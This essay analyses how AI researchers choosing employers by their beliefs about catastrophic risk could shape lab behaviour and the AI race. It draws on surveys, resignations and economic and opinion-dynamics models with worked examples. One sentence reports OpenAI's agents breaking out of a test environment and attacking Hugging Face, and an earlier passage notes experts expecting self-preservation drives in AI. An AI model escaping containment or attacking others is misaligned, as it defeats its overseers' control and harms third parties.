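# How researchers' sorting into AI labs by risk belief affects the AI race

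## What it means for researchers to sort by risk belief

Researchers sort by risk belief when they choose, avoid or leave employers because of their beliefs about AI's risks. Jacob Coxon, who trained large AI models at OpenAI, moved to its rival Anthropic in 2026 because he thought it was more cautious, according to The Standard's *'They're playing with our lives': AI researcher quits Anthropic*. That September he resigned and left the industry, accusing both companies of racing towards a technology they could not handle responsibly.

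AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, compete with each other and recruit from the same pool of researchers. Those researchers disagree widely about whether the technology could end in catastrophe. If the worried ones stay away from the labs that take the most risk, those labs might lose people who would have slowed them down from inside, or people they need to go fast. Economists and game theorists have studied parts of this problem, such as who leaves an organisation and how rivals behave in a race. No known model combines a researcher's choice of employer with an AI race, so any answer has to draw on work on separate questions and infer how the findings fit together.

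### Risk estimates and why they differ

A risk estimate is the probability that a person or a lab gives to AI causing a catastrophe, under stated conditions. One person could give different estimates for different outcomes, time frames or conditions without contradicting themselves. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what their developers intend), puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, gives 70%, assuming neither stronger regulation nor a coordinated slowdown happens, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls experts and practised forecasters, has asked about a catastrophe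 that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*.

The largest body of comparable answers comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers who publish at leading machine-learning venues since 2016. It asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, compared with a median of 5% in 2023. Across three versions of the question combined, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%. The spread of answers matters more for sorting than the median or mean. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that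 answers in the 2023 round ranged from 0% to 100%.

Part of the reason is that there is no track record from which to estimate the risk, so people rely on their picture of what the technology is. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but conceded that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

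Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Some saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and can always be switched off. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. On a five-point scale of agreement with the claim that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Experts who knew the safety literature better tended to be more concerned, but the link was weak. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on) had a correlation of −0.23 with agreement with that claim. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. The correlation doesn't establish this, since people who are already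 worried may read more about the risks. Safety researchers made up less than a tenth of the sample, and most of them came through a single fellowship.

Much of the disagreement about timelines is an artefact of wording. In the AI Impacts survey, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2042, but the median date for full automation of every occupation was 2098. Answers about extinction seem to depend less on wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that, of four wordings used in 2023, three produced a median of 5% and one produced 10%. A bigger worry is who answers the surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts also thinks its survey probably reaches too few people at the frontier labs, because those companies publish less and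 less at the venues from which it draws its sample. The best survey is therefore least informative about the researchers whose sorting would matter most to a race.

### How a lab comes to act on an estimate

A lab's "risk estimate" is shorthand for the judgment behind its decisions, rather than a probability held the way a person holds one. That judgment has several sources. Leaders contribute their own estimates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Staff shape the judgment through what they choose to test, what they report upwards and what they refuse to do. Labs also publish reports on the dangers of their systems, which outsiders can challenge. METR, an organisation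 that evaluates AI systems, challenged the methodology of one such report, as Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary on the company.

These sources can differ even within one lab. Hubinger, whose estimate for the decade is above 10%, also calls the risk from current models low. Two labs whose staff disagree sharply about the next ten years could both truthfully report that this year's model poses little risk. Published reports are therefore a weak substitute for asking the people who work at the labs when comparing them.

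### Sorting, persuasion and incentives

Suppose two labs employ four researchers each, and in each lab two people put the risk at 5% and two at 30%. Both labs average 17.5%. Now the two worried researchers at one lab swap jobs with the two unworried researchers at the other. One lab averages 5% and the other 30%, nobody has changed an estimate, and the average across all eight is still 17.5%. That is sorting in its pure form: the matching of researchers to employers by belief, through applications, hiring and departures, without anyone changing their mind. (If a worried researcher leaves the industry altogether, as Coxon did, the average across the labs falls too.)

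Self-selection can shift a group's average belief substantially. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who choose to attend such an event are clearly not a random sample, but the surveys also differed in wording and year, so self-selection doesn't explain the whole gap.

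Persuasion could also produce the same gap between two labs. A researcher might arrive with an estimate of 5%, spend three years among colleagues who say 30%, and come to agree with them. So far there is little evidence that argument changes experts' minds. Field had respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and found at most a slight rise in concern. But a five-minute reading is far less exposure than years in an office, so this result doesn't show that colleagues have no influence.

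Incentives can also lead people to act against their beliefs. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote after Coxon's resignation that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, that concern rises with seniority, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes the same mismatch among the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who have cited risks of roughly 10–25% while continuing development. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks. Its stated reason was that less cautious rivals would dominate if it paused alone, which doesn't imply any change in how dangerous it thinks the technology is. Pay can affect individuals similarly. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he resigned two months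 before his Anthropic shares would have vested; a colleague with the same fears and a larger stake might well have stayed.

Distinguishing sorting from changes in belief and from the effects of incentives requires data that follow the same researchers over time. If researchers' risk estimates stay the same as they move between labs, that is sorting. If their estimates change after they arrive, colleagues or new evidence caused the change. If private estimates match across labs but conduct differs, incentives are the likelier explanation.

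Coxon's comparison of the two labs shows how hard it is to separate the causes. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which could reflect who joined or what they learned there. In his account, Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but feel they must get there first, which is an incentive. The comparison is also one man's impression. Williams's 70% figure came from inside OpenAI, so any sorting between the two labs is far from complete.

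### Exit, voice and the race

Someone who disagrees with an employer can leave, or can stay and object, refuse or organise. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice, and argued that easy exit can weaken voice. Both have been common at AI labs. Anthropic began with an exit, when its founders quit OpenAI and started the company in 2021, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In July 2026, more than 1,100 staff across the top AI firms used voice when they signed a petition asking the US government to support a mechanism to pace AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). The petition was unusual as a form of voice because it was addressed to the government and because Amodei, one of the bosses, also signed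 it.

Worry about AI risk doesn't by itself determine whether a researcher works inside a lab or outside one. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed current and former lab employees in 2026, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises their reasons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees are not representative, but these two cases are enough to show that sorting also depends on how much good researchers believe they can do from inside a lab.

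A race model is a formal game in which labs compete to build a powerful technology first, and each lab chooses how much care to take over safety. A more careful lab works more slowly and so is less likely to win, but if it does win, its system is less likely to cause a catastrophe, which would hurt the losers as well. Each lab considers what the others will do, and the modeller looks for a set of choices in which no lab would gain by changing only its own. A lab that thinks the danger is small sees little harm in cutting safety, and a lab that dreads a rival's victory will accept more danger to prevent it. If sorting affects a race, it presumably does so by changing what a lab believes, how fast it can work, or whether its leaders can carry out the choice they prefer.

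Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that executives and researchers at the labs also believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, disagrees. He thinks the companies overstate how much of this is a coordination problem and that they could stop unilaterally.

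### The claims to test

In any comparison, the cautious lab is the one that gives up the least safety for speed, and the aggressive lab is the one that gives up the most. These terms describe conduct, so an aggressive lab's leaders may be as worried about AI risk as any other lab's.

As worried researchers avoid or leave the aggressive lab, a smaller share of its remaining staff disagree with its leaders about risk. The best evidence would be records of researchers' moves between labs, matched to their beliefs about risk, along with anonymous staff surveys broken down by employer. Formal models of departure can estimate how much dissent should remain under given assumptions. Public objections are a poor measure because people can disagree in silence. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) provides a rough baseline, reporting that more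 than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A lab that hired from that population without regard to belief would take in many potential dissenters. Finding very few of them there would suggest sorting or persuasion.

**Sorting widens the gap between labs' risk estimates.** Part of this happens simply because people move, as in the job swap, even if nobody changes their mind. A stronger claim is that labs full of like-minded people then drift further apart because nobody nearby disagrees, so persuasion would add to the effect of sorting. Models of opinion change and experiments on like-minded groups are relevant to this claim, and repeated surveys asking the same question at several labs could measure the drift directly. Shared evidence pushes the labs' estimates closer together. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment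 in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, researchers at every lab could learn from it. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. His statement suggests that the worried researchers have not all gone to Anthropic.

**Weaker employee restraint.** The claim is that sorting makes staff at the aggressive lab less able to stop or slow their leaders' decisions. Having fewer dissenters doesn't necessarily have this effect, since five people the lab can't replace may have more leverage than fifty it can. The most direct evidence comes from cases in which employees tried to restrain a lab, and field studies of other organisations can show how departures affect those who stay. Departures may also lead remaining staff to speak out. Coxon's resignation prompted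 Hubinger and Marks, both still at Anthropic, to back parts of his account in public.

**The opposing claim** is that sorting deprives the aggressive lab of talent and so slows it down. Hiring records, pay, unfilled posts and the pace of work after departures would help test this, and researchers can use race models to work out how a loss of speed affects rivals' choices. The claim is plausible because the people who leave over risk are not only safety staff, whom a reckless employer might be glad to lose. Coxon, for example, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data. But a departure that slows one lab can speed up another. OpenAI's losses in 2021 created a competitor, and its loss of Coxon briefly strengthened that same competitor. Much also depends on how easily the aggressive lab can replace those who leave. If it can fill each post within weeks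 from applicants who see little danger, it keeps nearly all of its speed while losing the dissent of those who left.

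## Models of who leaves and how much dissent remains

How much dissent a lab loses through departures depends on who leaves first. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman argued that a firm that raises its price first loses the customers who barely thought the product worth buying, but a firm whose quality falls may first lose the customers who cared most about quality. They notice the decline soonest and will pay for something better, and they would also have complained the loudest. In his example, when a state school declines, the parents who would have fought hardest to improve it move their children to private schools.

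Hirschman came to the problem through Nigeria's railways, which stayed inefficient despite competition from lorries. The state covered the railways' losses, so managers had little reason to worry about losing customers, and the shippers with most reason to protest had already switched to lorries. By inference, an AI lab with ample capital and many applicants is in a similar position, since each departure over risk does it little harm and removes a critic.

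But the option of exit can also strengthen voice. Managers find it harder to ignore a complaint from a researcher with an offer from a rival than from one who has nowhere else to go. A cautious lab that hires worried people therefore takes dissenters away from its competitors but gives those who stay more bargaining power. Which effect is larger depends partly on what Hirschman called loyalty, an attachment that leads people to put off leaving and try to change the organisation first.

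Hirschman also noticed that people who leave some organisations are still affected by what those organisations produce. A researcher who quits an AI lab would still suffer any catastrophe that the lab caused. Such people have a reason to stay and object, but they may stay too long. He discussed US officials in the Johnson administration who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and so could discount them. A count of worried staff can overstate how much employees restrain a lab, because its leaders may discount their objections in the same way.

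Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, applied similar reasoning to groups held together by a belief. Physicists can cool a trapped gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. Yudkowsky suggested that a cult behaves similarly after a failed prophecy. The most sceptical members leave, so the average remaining member is more devout even if nobody's faith has grown. The usual explanation for this greater devotion is cognitive dissonance, in which people who have given up a great deal for a belief strengthen it rather than admit a mistake. Yudkowsky thought that the remaining members might also strengthen each other's belief.

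Departures of this kind can set off further departures by lowering the average risk estimate among those who remain. Suppose five researchers put the risk at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, and anyone more than 20 points above the group's average leaves. The average is 27%, so only the researcher at 60% leaves. The average then falls to about 19%, and the researcher at 40%, who is now more than 20 points above it, leaves too. The remaining three average about 12%, and all of them stay.

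The evidence in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* is anecdotal. Yudkowsky describes a mailing list that moved left after a few members insulted its libertarians until most of them quit, and a split among Ayn Rand's followers that reportedly left the more fanatical ones with her. His cult example comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a study that later critics have disputed. He also doesn't measure who leaves first. The first people to leave an AI lab might be those with the best outside offers. If they are as worried as their colleagues, the lab's average risk estimate stays the same.

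Yudkowsky also said in an aside that an articulate member who disagrees with everything makes milder disagreement look normal, so losing that person can silence several others. This may matter more for how much dissent remains than his physics analogy does. He advised readers to treat the idea with caution, since his own attempts to moderate online discussion based on it had not gone especially well.

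### Why a leader might listen to someone with no veto

Hirschman's complainers try to change managers' minds, but staff can also influence a decision without complaining, because somebody has to carry it out. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models an organisation with two members. A decision maker with information about the available projects chooses one, and an implementer who may lack that information carries it out. Each has a personal preference between the projects, and success depends on both the choice and the implementer's effort. The implementer can't overrule the decision maker but can work less hard, which a 2005 draft called "passive resistance".

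A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the discipline works. A lab's leader must choose between a fast release and a careful one. She values a successful fast release at 10 and a successful careful one at 8. Only she sees the evidence, which is either good or bad for the fast release. With full effort, the fast release succeeds 80% of the time if the evidence is good and 50% if it is bad. The careful release, also with full effort, succeeds 60% of the time in both cases.

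If the implementer shares her preference for speed, he gives either plan full effort. With good evidence, the fast plan is worth 8.0 to her and the careful plan 4.8. With bad evidence, the fast plan is worth 5.0 and the careful plan is still worth 4.8. She therefore orders the fast release whatever the evidence.

Now suppose the implementer dislikes the fast plan and gives it only 90% of his effort, which cuts its chance of success in proportion. With bad evidence, the fast plan is now worth 4.5, so she switches to the careful one. With good evidence, it is worth 7.2, so she still goes fast. Because her choice now depends on the evidence, the implementer can infer from an order to go fast that the evidence was good, which gives him a reason to put in as much as 90%. If he thought she would order a fast release regardless, he would learn nothing from the order and might put in much less effort.

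Landier and colleagues attribute these two benefits to dissent. It encourages leaders to use objective information, and it makes their orders more credible. Dissent also lowers motivation, so the leader in the example gets 7.2 instead of 8.0 when the fast plan is the right one. A lab that cares only about its own success might therefore want some dissenters but not too many.

Applying this model to AI labs is an inference. If worried implementers leave the aggressive lab and enthusiasts replace them, its leaders can follow their preferences with less regard for warning signs, even if they are no more reckless than before. But the model fits AI labs only loosely, because resistance in the model works by making the project more likely to fail, which the decision maker wants to avoid. A lab's product could succeed commercially and still raise the risk of catastrophe, so an implementer's reluctance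 would reflect a harm that the leader may not count as failure. Half-hearted work could also be dangerous if it is the safety testing that gets neglected.

A lab could instead give someone the formal power to refuse. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar model a trading floor where a trader selects an asset and a risk manager decides whether to approve it, and they ask when this arrangement fails. By analogy, a safety team that could block a release wouldn't need to rely on slow work. Sorting could still weaken the arrangement if the only people willing to take the safety job expected to approve nearly everything.

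### Shared vision and the price of staff

Leaders also influence who applies. Van den Steen (2005), in *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision*, shows that a manager with vision, defined as a strong belief about the right course of action, attracts employees with similar beliefs. Someone who thinks rapid deployment is the right course expects a firm that pursues it to do well and their own work there to succeed, so they find a job there more attractive at a given salary than someone who thinks rapid deployment is a mistake. If the manager is wavering, neither applicant can be sure what the firm will do, so their beliefs matter less to the choice.

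By inference, the labs whose leaders have the firmest public views on AI risk should have the most uniform staff. Coxon's move to Anthropic fits this pattern, though one move isn't enough to test it. According to Van den Steen, such alignment also gives a company direction and affects coordination. So a lab may lose the discipline that Landier and colleagues describe but gain speed from agreement.

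Colleagues and hiring managers can add to the sorting. In *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)*, Van den Steen argues that when performance depends on correct decisions, people prefer to work with others who share their beliefs, because they expect such colleagues to "do the right thing". But an aggressive lab's managers may care more about skill than agreement. In Leal's *Hiring Intrinsically Motivated Agents* (2025), 96 participants, mostly students, acted as managers and valued real workers for a paid arithmetic job. The participants knew how many sums each worker had solved and how many tokens the worker had shared with a stranger. Where workers could profit by shirking, one more correct sum added about three times as much value as one more shared token, and just over eight times as much among participants in science and engineering fields. But the most generous third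 of managers put 76% more value on generosity than the rest.

Leal's experiment concerned generosity, which is quite different from a belief about AI, but it suggests that employers who hire for ability can end up with people who don't share their values, particularly in technical fields. An aggressive lab that hired for ability would take on some researchers worried about AI risk, as long as they applied.

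Whether money could persuade them to apply is a question for which economists have a fairly exact model. In Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, an employer values a project's success at π, and a worker chooses an effort *e* that equals the probability of success. Effort costs the worker *e*²/2. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus *b* if the project succeeds. Some workers also care about the organisation's mission, and for them success has a personal value θ. A worker then chooses

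*e* = *b* + θ.

A bonus and a sense of mission are thus perfect substitutes in producing effort, but the employer has to pay for only one of them. Its expected gain, before the fixed wage, is (π − *b*)(*b* + θ). If the worker has poor alternatives elsewhere and values success less than the employer does, the best bonus is

*b* = (π − θ)/2.

The table applies these formulas with invented values, setting π at 0.6 and the fixed wage at zero. The last row represents a worried researcher at an aggressive lab who would regard the project's success as harmful. This makes θ negative, which Besley and Ghatak don't allow.

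| Worker | θ | Bonus | Effort | Employer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the mission | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Prefers a different mission | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Cares only about money | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Thinks success harmful | −0.3 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The worried researcher receives three times the believer's bonus and supplies a third of the effort. Besley and Ghatak prove that when workers can move freely, a stable arrangement must pair each worker with an employer of the same type, because a well-matched pair always produces more to share. The table also shows why a high bonus can signal low commitment. Besley and Ghatak find that across mission-driven organisations, bigger bonuses go with less effort, although raising any one worker's bonus would make them work harder.

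Higher pay can in principle undo sorting, but a lab has no need to offer it until it runs out of applicants who don't mind its safety record. Suppose an aggressive lab has 60 suitable applicants who don't mind and 40 who would want 50% more pay to work there. It can fill 50 jobs from the first group at the ordinary rate, and has to pay the premium only if it needs more than 60 people. Experiments outside AI have measured how large such premiums are. Sorting would therefore persist if indifferent applicants were plentiful and weaken if talent were severely short.

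Paying enough to recruit worried researchers wouldn't necessarily restore the restraint a lab had lost. Those who accept are those most willing to put money ahead of their objections, and unvested shares give them more to lose by refusing an order. But Besley and Ghatak's model assumes workers have no wealth, and a researcher whose shares have already paid out can afford to be dismissed. So pay could weaken employee restraint for a few years and then strengthen it.

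When profit-seeking employers compete for scarce workers in the model, their offers determine the minimum a mission-driven employer must pay. Suppose a profit-seeking employer has a project worth 0.7 and offers all of that value as a bonus. To keep the believer in the table, the mission-driven employer must then raise its bonus from 0.15 to 0.40. This is still 0.3 less than the rival's bonus, but the mission-driven employer's expected gain falls from 0.20 to 0.14. This suggests that an aggressive lab can raise a cautious lab's staff costs without hiring any of its staff.

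An employer could also attract people by changing what it does. Besley and Ghatak consider an employer and a worker with different ideal missions. In their example, if the employer can commit to a mission by contract, the best choice is the midpoint between the two, and the worker then puts in more effort for a smaller bonus. An aggressive lab that needed worried researchers would thus have a reason to adopt a more careful policy, even if none of them ever refused to work. Sorting removes that reason if the lab can fill its posts with enthusiasts. The compromise also works only if applicants believe the lab's promise, and Anthropic's abandoned pledge to halt development may make such promises harder to believe.

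Another drawback of matching, in their account, is that it makes organisations conservative, or resistant to change. Staff who joined a lab because they wanted to move fast could make it hard to slow down, even for a leader who had become worried, and their restraint on the leader would then work against caution.

### Two labs of 100 researchers

These models don't show how much sorting it would take to change what a lab can do. The following illustration, with invented numbers, is one way to think about it. Two labs have 100 researchers each. At each lab, 50 people put the probability of catastrophe at 0.9 if development goes ahead at full speed, and 50 put it at 0.3. Both labs average 0.6. Now 25 of the more worried researchers at one lab swap places with 25 of the less worried at the other:

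| | More worried | Less worried | Average risk estimate | Share willing to do the risky project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either lab before the swap | 50 | 50 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Cautious lab after | 75 | 25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Aggressive lab after | 25 | 75 | 0.45 | 75% |

Suppose a risky project can go ahead only if 70% of a lab's researchers are willing to work on it, and that everyone at 0.9 refuses. Before the swap, neither lab could proceed. Afterwards the aggressive lab can, even though the industry employs as many objectors as before. The cautious lab has 25 more people who would refuse, but they add no further restraint because it already couldn't proceed. The new averages could also change how the labs race each other, but this result doesn't depend on that.

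This result depends on the 70% requirement. If the project needed 40% of staff, both labs could proceed before the swap but only the aggressive one could afterwards, so sorting would add restraint at the cautious lab and remove none at the other. For this swap, sorting lets the aggressive lab proceed if the requirement is between 50% and 75%, and stops the cautious lab if it is between 25% and 50%. Sorting makes no difference below 25%, where both labs go ahead, or above 75%, where neither does. Nobody has measured where real projects fall, so anyone arguing that sorting weakens restraint overall needs a reason to think that risky projects require broad support.

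If 30 of the worried researchers quit one of the original labs and nobody replaces them, 70 people remain, of whom 50 are willing to work on the project. That is 71%, so the project proceeds, but the lab has 30% fewer people. The claim that sorting slows the aggressive lab down is based on this loss of talent. The loss mostly affects the lab's other work, since the people who left would have refused this project anyway. If they had been maintaining the computing systems that everyone relies on, the lab could slow down a great deal.

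The same variant exposes a weakness in the percentage rule. The lab has 50 willing researchers both before and after the departures, so a project that needs 70 still can't go ahead. A percentage makes more sense where objectors can obstruct a project that others staff, for instance by withholding approval or refusing to share tools, because their departure then removes an obstacle. Where the constraint is labour, the lab gains nothing until it hires willing replacements.

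### Refusal, replacement and key people

In the example, every researcher at 0.9 refuses, but in reality people can lose their jobs for refusing. Among the 50 worried researchers at an unsorted lab, more than 30 must refuse to keep the willing share below 70%. If only half of them do, the project has 75 willing staff and goes ahead even without sorting. Sorting therefore reduces restraint only if it removes researchers who would have refused, and a high risk estimate alone doesn't identify them.

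Refusing is also safer for researchers when their colleagues refuse too. Suppose a worried researcher will refuse only if at least 30 colleagues do the same. At the unsorted lab, all 50 worried researchers can refuse together. After the swap, the aggressive lab has only half as many, 25, so none of them refuses and all 100 staff appear to support the project.

A lab can change how much its researchers risk by objecting. In *Rules of engagement, credibility and the political economy of organizational dissent*, Argyres and Mui use game theory to study how an organisation's rules affect whether its members speak up. They find that "logic-based and balanced" rules of engagement can bring out useful dissent while limiting the opportunism that an open invitation to object might encourage. A lab with 25 worried researchers and good protection for objectors could have more effective dissent than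 one with 50 and no such protection. The leaders who most want to proceed have the least reason to provide that protection, unless they accept Landier and colleagues' argument that dissent improves leaders' decisions.

Who a lab hires matters as much as who leaves it. If the lab that lost 30 worried researchers refills every post and half of the recruits are willing to work on the risky project, 65 of its 100 staff are willing, and the project stops again. It continues only if at least two-thirds of the recruits are willing. A lab that hired without regard to belief might not reach that figure, since many AI researchers favour a slowdown, although favouring one is much easier than refusing to work on a project. Restraint disappears for good when applicants are disproportionately willing to do such work, which Van den Steen's model predicts for a lab whose leader is known for wanting speed.

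Percentages may also be the wrong measure if a handful of people can stop a project. Suppose five researchers have skills the lab can't replace, and any one of them can stop the project by refusing to work on it. If half of all researchers would refuse and the five are a random sample, the chance that at least one refuses is 97%. At the aggressive lab after the swap, where a quarter would refuse, it is still 76%. On these assumptions, a good deal of sorting leaves most of the restraint in place. But leaders choose whom to trust with critical work, and if they choose people who agree with them, the chance of a refusal could be much lower.

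Research on company management gives some support to the idea that a few senior people matter. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005), in *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance*, count a top executive as independent of the chief executive if they joined the firm before the chief executive's appointment. Firms with a smaller fraction of independent executives tended to have more managerial slack and lower profitability. This is a correlation, and independent executives might avoid or leave firms that are doing badly. The measure also concerns loyalty to a boss, which may be unrelated to beliefs about risk. If independent executives do improve how a firm is run, though, losing two or three senior sceptics could reduce a lab's restraint more than losing 25 junior ones, even though the average belief across its staff would barely change.

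## Models of whether separated labs' estimates drift apart

The job swaps described earlier changed the labs' average risk estimates only by changing who worked where (composition). How the gap between the labs changes afterwards depends on how the people at each lab learn. They may hear so little from the other lab that the gap closes very slowly (slow correction). Or discussion inside each lab may make its average more extreme, so that a lab at 0.9 rises to 0.95 and a lab at 0.3 falls to 0.2 (active divergence). More contact between labs should speed up correction, but it might not stop active divergence, because people can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

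### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot gave the standard model of people learning from one another its modern form in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear:

*b*ᵢ(*t*) = Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ *b*ⱼ(*t* − 1).

Here *b*ᵢ(*t*) is person *i*'s estimate after round *t*, and *T*ᵢⱼ is the weight person *i* gives to person *j*. Each person's weights add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round.

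In *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, Golub and Jackson (2012) used this model to study homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself and so to listen mostly to them. They found that homophily slows agreement, but the number of contacts people have has almost no effect on how quickly they agree.

Suppose sorting is complete, so that everyone at the cautious lab puts the risk at 0.9 and everyone at an aggressive lab of the same size puts it at 0.3. In each round, researchers give weight *h* to the average estimate at their own lab and 1 − *h* to the average at the other. After one round, the average is 0.9*h* + 0.3(1 − *h*) at the cautious lab and 0.3*h* + 0.9(1 − *h*) at the aggressive lab. The gap between them is 0.6(2*h* − 1), and each later round multiplies it by 2*h* − 1.

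| Weight on own lab (*h*) | Gap multiplied each round by | Gap after one round | Gap after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.0002 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The average across both labs stays at 0.6. With *h* at 0.95, the labs' estimates are about 0.78 and 0.42 after five rounds, and the gap takes about seven rounds to halve. With *h* at 0.99, halving takes about 34 rounds, so once labs are already fairly closed, losing a little more outside contact greatly slows convergence. The model doesn't specify how long a round lasts, which could be a week of conversation or a year of publications.

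For two groups of equal size, 2*h* − 1 equals Golub and Jackson's measure of homophily. Their main theorem covers any number of groups in a large population. Under it, the time to reach consensus is roughly log *n* / log(1/homophily), accurate to within a factor of two, where *n* is the number of people. For 200 researchers, the formula gives about 50 rounds when *h* is 0.95 and about three when *h* is 0.6. The time wouldn't change if everyone doubled their contacts but kept the same proportion inside their own lab. This suggests that an extra conference between labs does little for agreement if internal discussion grows just as fast.

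Golub and Jackson begin with an apparent case of slow correction. In October 2004, 47% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats in a US poll believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. Sixteen months later the figures were 41% and 7%, so the gap had shrunk by only four points.

They also show that discussion within groups can make a collective judgment worse before it gets better. Suppose 60 researchers work at an aggressive lab and 40 at a cautious one, and each has seen one piece of evidence, which is alarming for 24 people at the aggressive lab and 36 at the cautious lab. Before any discussion, 60 of the 100 would vote for a slowdown. After people talk within their own labs, everyone adopts their lab's average view, which is reassuring at the aggressive lab and alarming at the cautious one, so the vote is 60 to 40 against. The majority favors a slowdown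 again only after enough contact between the labs. AI labs don't hold such votes, but an industry-wide survey or petition could mislead in the same way.

Averaging never widens the gap, however slowly it works. A person's new estimate lies between the highest and lowest they have heard, so nobody can move outside the original range. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2013), in *Biased assimilation, homophily, and the dynamics of polarization*, show that repeated averaging leaves opinions less divergent than at the start, however strongly people prefer others like themselves.

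Some of the model's assumptions make agreement look easier than it probably is. Golub and Jackson assume that people's beliefs don't affect whom they listen to, but when researchers change employer over risk, their beliefs do affect this. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of such models, describes versions in which opinions and contacts change together. In these versions, averaging can leave lasting polarisation even when everyone treats evidence fairly, because people cut the ties that would have moderated their views.

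People may also keep giving some weight to their initial belief. In a variant in Golub and Jackson's appendix, everyone always does this, and the group never reaches consensus. If researchers give their starting estimate 20% of the weight, the gap in the example settles at about 0.43 when *h* is 0.95 and 0.14 when *h* is 0.6. Sorting would then leave a permanent gap, though a smaller one than it first created.

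Colleagues may influence each other less than any of these models assumes. In *The Dynamics of Networks and Homophily*, Jackson, Nei and colleagues followed university students for several years and found that they tended to associate with others who had similar risk preferences and altruism, but found little evidence that associates grew more alike in these traits. If beliefs about AI behave similarly, most of the gap between labs would come from who joins and leaves each lab rather than from colleagues changing each other's views.

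### What can widen the gap

In Dandekar and colleagues' model, homophily can drive opinions further apart only if people also show biased assimilation, meaning they readily accept evidence that fits their view and scrutinise evidence that doesn't.

An invented rule shows how two labs' risk estimates could drift apart on identical evidence. The cautious lab starts at 0.9 and the aggressive lab at 0.3, and both read a report in which half the findings are alarming and half are reassuring. Readers weight the alarming findings by the square of their own risk estimate, and the reassuring ones by the square of one minus that estimate. At the cautious lab the weights are 0.81 and 0.01, so the report seems 99% alarming. At the aggressive lab they are 0.09 and 0.49, so it seems only 16% alarming. If everyone then moves their estimate halfway towards their reading of the report, the labs end up at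 about 0.94 and 0.23, and the gap between them grows from 0.6 to about 0.72.

In the model from *Opinion dynamics with backfire effect and biased assimilation*, a population can polarise without any sorting by opinion (homophily), because people tend to move away from views they dislike. Whether it does depends on how entrenched people are and how strong their initial opinions were.

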